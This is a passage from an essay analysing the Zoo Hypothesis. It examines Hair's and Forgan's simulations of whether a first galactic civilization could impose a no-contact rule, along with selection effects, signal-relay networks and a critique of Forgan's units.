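Another reply is that we are the first. Hair assumes we are not, and his model makes it very unlikely that we are. Even with only ten civilizations and the widest spread, the chance that none of the other nine has arrived by now is less than one in 50,000. But this result depends on the values he chose for N and the mean date, and we can infer little about N from our own existence.

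Kipping and Lewis (2024) point out in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* that anyone who asks how common technology is must live on a planet where it arose, however rare it is. They calculate the fraction of available places that civilizations occupy as λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the rate at which civilizations appear in an empty place divided by the rate at which they disappear from an occupied one. Since λ could be almost any size, they expect the fraction to be close to either zero or one, so a Galaxy with nobody else in it would need no special explanation.

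The selection effect is stronger if expanding civilizations take over the planets they reach, because species like ours can then evolve only where none has arrived. Olson models this by multiplying the rate at which civilizations appear by the fraction of the universe still unoccupied.

If an early civilization settled every habitable planet in 990 of 1,000 galaxies, any species that evolved later would live in one of the ten left unsettled. Its astronomers could correctly calculate that a typical galaxy filled up billions of years ago, but they should not be surprised to find their own empty. Hair's averages for the first civilization's lead likewise cover all possible histories of the Galaxy, including many in which we could never have evolved.

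This removes the surprise, but it doesn't make neighbours likely. In Olson's model, which assumes that our arrival date is fairly typical, a region with perhaps a hundred million large galaxies might produce one expanding civilization in a billion years. It is also unlikely that one is crossing our own Galaxy now. Kipping and Lewis point out that even slow probes would fill the Galaxy within about a billion years, so living during that period would be another coincidence. They suggest looking for expanding civilizations much farther away.

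The selection effect can also support Hair's argument. Suppose that in 50 of the 990 settled galaxies, the first civilization leaves alone any planet with native life. Later species can then evolve in 60 galaxies, and 50 of those are zoos. Even if very few early civilizations protect native life, a large share of later species could owe their existence to that protection.

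## Whether the first civilization could influence all the others

Hair's first gap is long enough that distance would not be a great obstacle to a first civilization that lasted. With 10,000 civilizations and a spread of 1,000 Myr, the gap averages 246 Myr. If civilizations arise in a ring 18 kpc across around the Galactic centre, a ship could cross the ring in that time at 0.02% of the speed of light, or about 70 kilometres per second. Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System at roughly a quarter of that speed.

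But the first civilization can't know which planet will produce the second, so it would have to settle or watch all the promising ones. Hair and Hedman's ships could do this in under 50 Myr. With these settings, the gap between the first and second civilizations is longer than 50 Myr in about four out of five histories.

Even if the first civilization reaches later ones in time, they may not adopt the rule, because they evolve separately and may want very different things. Hair answered this objection with the work of Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas and tools spread through societies. Some innovations are too useful to give up once people have them, so Hair thought that civilizations in contact might converge in their norms as well as their technology.

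This works better for useful technologies than for prohibitions. A farmer adopts a better seed because it improves the farmer's own harvest, whereas a rule against settling inhabited worlds restricts the civilization that keeps it and benefits species that may not exist yet. Crawford says that assuming several civilizations would keep the same zoo rules is a case of the "monocultural fallacy", a term he takes from the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues. A rule that doesn't benefit those who follow it probably needs someone to teach and enforce it, so it matters which civilizations can reach others, and when.

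### Forgan's chain of culture

In his 2011 paper, Forgan asked whether each civilization could pass its culture to the next. He assumed that uniformity of motive would probably fail if a civilization became technological before hearing from its predecessor. Since nothing travels faster than light, he could test each link in this "chain of culture" with one quantity:

H = c²(gap)² − (distance)²

Here c is the speed of light, the gap is the time between the two civilizations' arrivals, and the distance is how far apart they are. If H is positive, a signal from the first civilization can reach the second before the second can receive it. If H is negative, the second develops on its own.

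For example, light takes about 33,000 years to cross 10 kpc. If the next civilization arises 10 kpc away after 250,000 years, H is about +5,800 kpc² and the signal gets there first. If it arises after 20,000 years, H is about −60 kpc² and the signal arrives too late.

Forgan first added positions to Hair's model. He scattered the civilizations at random over a flat ring between 7 and 9 kpc from the Galactic centre, roughly the zone that Lineweaver and colleagues identified, with no relation between where and when each one arose. He reported that, for all five settings he took from Hair, H swung rapidly between positive and negative values and averaged about zero, so the chain broke repeatedly.

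He then used his more detailed simulations of stars, planets and evolving life, with 30 runs each for a sparse and a crowded Galaxy. In these, a civilization's arrival date depends weakly on its distance from the Galactic centre, because heavy elements built up at different rates in different places. This dependence didn't make neighbours arise in an order that kept the chain of influence intact. Every run of the sparse Galaxy had at least one broken link. In the crowded Galaxy, H was usually negative and almost never far above zero. Forgan concluded that the Galaxy would contain several separate hegemonies, any of which might contact us.

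Hair allowed one exception, a very long-lived early civilization that could repair the chain wherever it broke. He considered this improbable, but the universe has so many galaxies that it might happen in some of them.

### A problem with the units

Some of Forgan's figures are inconsistent with the speed of light. He reports H values of about 2,000 kpc² early in the sparse simulation, and says that those civilizations could signal to their successors for about 50 Myr before the successors could listen. The square root of H is about 45 kpc, and light, which travels 307 kpc per Myr, covers that distance in about 0.15 Myr, less than 1/300 of the time he gives. His figure would follow if light travelled only 1 kpc per Myr.

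The rest of the paper supports the same conclusion. A gap of 300 Myr, the longest Hair gives for the sparse Galaxy, corresponds to an H of more than 8 billion kpc². In the crowded Galaxy the gaps reach about 1 Myr, for which H should be around +94,000 kpc², yet he found almost no values far above zero. His calculation seems to have used a signal speed of about 0.3% of the speed of light. If so, his results apply better to slow ships than to radio signals.

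We can redo the toy model with the correct speed. In the middle of the sequence, 10,000 civilizations with a spread of 1,000 Myr arrive 0.25 Myr apart on average. The gaps there are roughly exponential, so the chance that one is shorter than the 0.033 Myr that light needs to cross 10 kpc, a typical distance between two points in the ring, is

1 − e^(−0.033/0.25) ≈ 12%.

The table repeats this for other settings and for slower forms of influence.

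| Civilizations | Spread (Myr) | Average gap mid-sequence (Myr) | Links broken at light speed | At 10% of light speed | At 1% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 38 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 3.8 | 0.9% | 8% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 12% | 73% | nearly all |

At light speed, nearly 900 links break over the whole sequence in the largest population, so the chain still fails there, though less often than Forgan's account suggests. With 1,000 civilizations, about six links break. With 100, there is a 94% chance that none break, which contradicts his finding that the chain breaks whatever the settings.

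Hair's statistical argument doesn't support the finding. He notes that the average H lies within one standard deviation of zero, where the standard deviation measures how much H varies between civilizations. But when gaps are exponentially distributed, their squares have a standard deviation more than twice their mean, so the average H would lie within one standard deviation of zero even if every link held.

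If influence requires someone to be physically present, Forgan's conclusion is much safer. He puts humanity's record speed at a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light and notes that hegemony would be essentially impossible at that speed, even in the sparse Galaxy. A trip of 10 kpc would take more than 3 billion years.

### What the chain leaves out

Testing only neighbouring links makes inheritance look more fragile than it is in one way and sturdier in another.

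A civilization that misses its immediate predecessor may still hear from an older one. In the 12% example, less than 1% of civilizations would miss both of the previous two, provided both were still transmitting. That leaves a few dozen out of 10,000 that heard neither, and a single dissenter among them would be enough to end the silence. But if the first civilization keeps transmitting, every civilization that arises more than about 60,000 years later will hear from it, because light takes at most that long to cross the ring. With a first gap of 246 Myr, all later civilizations arise late enough to hear from the first.

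However, H does not depend on how long civilizations last. A first gap of 246 Myr gives a very large positive H even if the first civilization died out after 10,000 years and its last signals left the Galaxy more than 200 million years before another civilization arose to hear them. Influence therefore depends less on the length of the gap and the speed of light than on whether anything of the first civilization remains.

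### A club or several cliques

Forgan added lifetimes in his 2016 paper. He widened the ring to span 6 to 10 kpc from the centre, gave it some thickness and placed more civilizations towards its inner edge, where there are more stars. He drew each civilization's arrival time and lifetime from bell curves. He counted two civilizations as connected only if a signal from the earlier one could arrive before the later one emerged and both could communicate before either went extinct.

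He then sorted the civilizations into groups. The first to arrive led the first group, and every later civilization connected to it joined. The earliest one left over led a second group, and so on until every civilization was in a group. If there was only one group, it would be a "Galactic Club" that could agree on a single rule, while several groups would be "Galactic Cliques", each with its own customs. He ran the model 30 times for every combination of settings.

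With an average lifetime of 100,000 years, narrow spreads in arrival time gave the fewest groups. At a spread of 1 Myr, the number of groups settled at about three once there were more than 1,000 civilizations. At 100 Myr, every civilization was in a group of its own until there were more than 300. Even at the busiest time, 300 civilizations with that spread arrive about 0.8 Myr apart, so one that lasts 0.1 Myr is usually gone before the next appears.

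When Forgan fixed the number of civilizations at 500 and varied their lifetimes, he found that they formed a single group only if their average lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years. His abstract instead lists the requirements as an average lifetime of several million years, a fairly large number of civilizations, and gaps of a few million years or less between their arrivals.

The longer lifetime fits his rules better. With 500 civilizations and a spread of 1 Myr, about 6 Myr separate the first arrival from the last. If a group's leader must still exist when its members arrive, a lifetime of 250,000 years is far too short for one group to include all 500. For the same reason, lifetimes of 100,000 years should produce dozens of groups at that spread, not three. The direction of his result is therefore more reliable than the numbers.

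He also concluded that one ancient, long-lived civilization would fail to unite the Galaxy, withdrawing the exception he had allowed in 2011. This is doubtful because his test didn't ensure that the first civilization was long-lived. He gave lifetimes a low average and a large standard deviation, which produces some long-lived civilizations, but the first may not be one of them. A first civilization that did last would miss only those arising within about 65,000 years of it, the time light needs to cross this wider ring, and at the spreads Hair used there would almost never be any.

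Forgan thought civilizations were unlikely to arise as close together in time as a club requires unless something synchronized evolution across the Galaxy. Annis proposed gamma-ray bursts for this role, but according to Forgan they would sterilize planets only within a few kpc, and even that is disputed.

Stars drift, which mixes neighbouring cliques, and cliques that meet might negotiate a common policy or have one forced on them. Forgan thought that if a single culture keeps us isolated, it has probably imposed the rule on others by political or military means. But a clique can abandon its treaties as new members join. Even if the Earth lies in the territory of a clique that forbids contact, a neighbouring clique can ignore the ban.

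### Why the two disagree about the spread

*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) describes the results of Hair's and Forgan's simulations of Galactic hegemony as inconsistent. The 2016 paper sharpened the disagreement. Hair prefers a wide spread of arrival times because it gives the first civilization a long time alone. Forgan needs a narrow spread, and notes that this is the opposite of what Hair wanted.

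Hair and Forgan can both be right, because they ask different questions. Hair asks whether the first civilization had time to set up a rule before any rival appeared. Forgan asks whether civilizations would exist at the same time and be able to agree on one. A longer gap between civilizations gives the first one more time to set up a rule but makes such an agreement harder. Hair can accept Forgan's result and reply that civilizations need not coexist, since he allows a tradition to outlast its founder.

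That reply is incomplete. Customs on Earth outlive their founders because other people carry them on, but no other civilization exists to do that before the second one arises.

The gaps between later arrivals also limit the first civilization's influence. With 10,000 civilizations and a spread of 1,000 Myr, arrivals don't reach an average of one per million years until about 2.2 billion years after the first. If civilizations typically last a million years, they could rarely pass the rule on directly to a successor before then. Hair's wide spread therefore gives the first civilization plenty of time to act but very few successors to continue its work. Its influence could last through the gaps only if its descendants, machines or records survived for billions of years.

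### Signals that outlive their senders

Civilizations can influence each other without coexisting, at least over short periods. Lares and colleagues give the example of two civilizations 100 light years apart that each last 50 years, the second appearing 80 years after the first. The first has been dead for 30 years when the second begins to listen. The first civilization's earliest signals arrive 20 years later, and the second can listen to them for its remaining 30 years.

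They also found that a civilization is most likely to make contact when it first acquires the technology, because signals may already be passing its planet. This fits Hair's comparison of later civilizations to children.

Tsumura (2026), in *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks*, studied whether such one-way contacts could form a network spanning the Galaxy. If all civilizations had to exist at the same time, a network would form only if each had, on average, about 4.5 currently active civilizations within detection range. When he let civilizations appear at different times and detect signals from extinct ones, the threshold for this average fell to about 1.3 for short detection ranges, and lower still for long ones.

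A message can also travel further than its sender could reach. In Tsumura's relay network, every civilization that receives a message repeats it for as long as it survives. A civilization that is already old when the message arrives has little time left to repeat it, but one that arises while the message is passing can repeat it for its whole life. A message can therefore pass through many generations of short-lived civilizations. The relay network needs a density only about 10% higher than one in which civilizations just listen.

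This is the best support so far for a tradition without a surviving founder, but it assumes a Galaxy with far more civilizations than Hair's. In Tsumura's reference case, 91 civilizations are active at any time and each lasts about 6,100 years. Maintaining that number for 10 billion years would take about 150 million civilizations. If 10,000 civilizations with Hair's spread of 1,000 Myr lasted only 6,100 years each, one would be alive only about 2% of the time even in the busiest period, so there would usually be nobody to relay the message to.

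Tsumura assumes that civilizations appear at a constant rate, and he warns that long-term changes in the rate could substantially alter the connections. He notes that in a region of fixed width, a long enough history will contain a quiet period that no link can cross. A direct link in his reference case spans at most about 12,000 years, and Hair's average first gap is about 20,000 times longer.

An automatic beacon could last longer than the society that built it. Lares and colleagues say this would make it easier for contacts to spread through time, but they leave beacons out of their model as speculative. In Hair's scenario, a beacon would have to work for hundreds of millions of years and make sense to species that evolved long after its makers had died.

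### Hearing a rule and keeping it

Tsumura assumes that every civilization that receives a message passes it on, and for this reason he calls his relay counts upper bounds. If only half of them did, the network would need about twice the density. His model also doesn't address whether recipients obey the message, and a civilization could pass on a ban on contact while breaking it.

The sender also could not easily check whether others were keeping to a treaty, because it might never receive a reply. Tsumura estimated how many contacts a civilization could have without making it too surprising that we have heard nothing, assuming for the sake of argument that we had searched the sky completely. On average, a civilization could hear up to 5.5 others during its lifetime. But if signals remain detectable over distances greater than light can travel in that lifetime, it would complete a two-way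 exchange with less than one on average.

Handing a rule down also means multiplying many probabilities together, which inheritance was supposed to avoid. Suppose each civilization learns the rule only from the one before, and 99.9% of handovers preserve it. The rule then has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers intact, and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. A founder that still exists, or machines that still do its work, could teach every newcomer directly, so that one civilization's mistake would not pass to all those after it. But the rule would then depend on continued supervision, a much stronger assumption than a long head start.

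We can already listen for radio messages, and nobody has told us the rule. This is evidence against any version in which newcomers learn it by radio as soon as they can listen. Perhaps the others wait until a species is more mature, or able to travel between the stars. Until then, they would have to watch it closely, since it could start sending messages to other planets before anyone told it not to.
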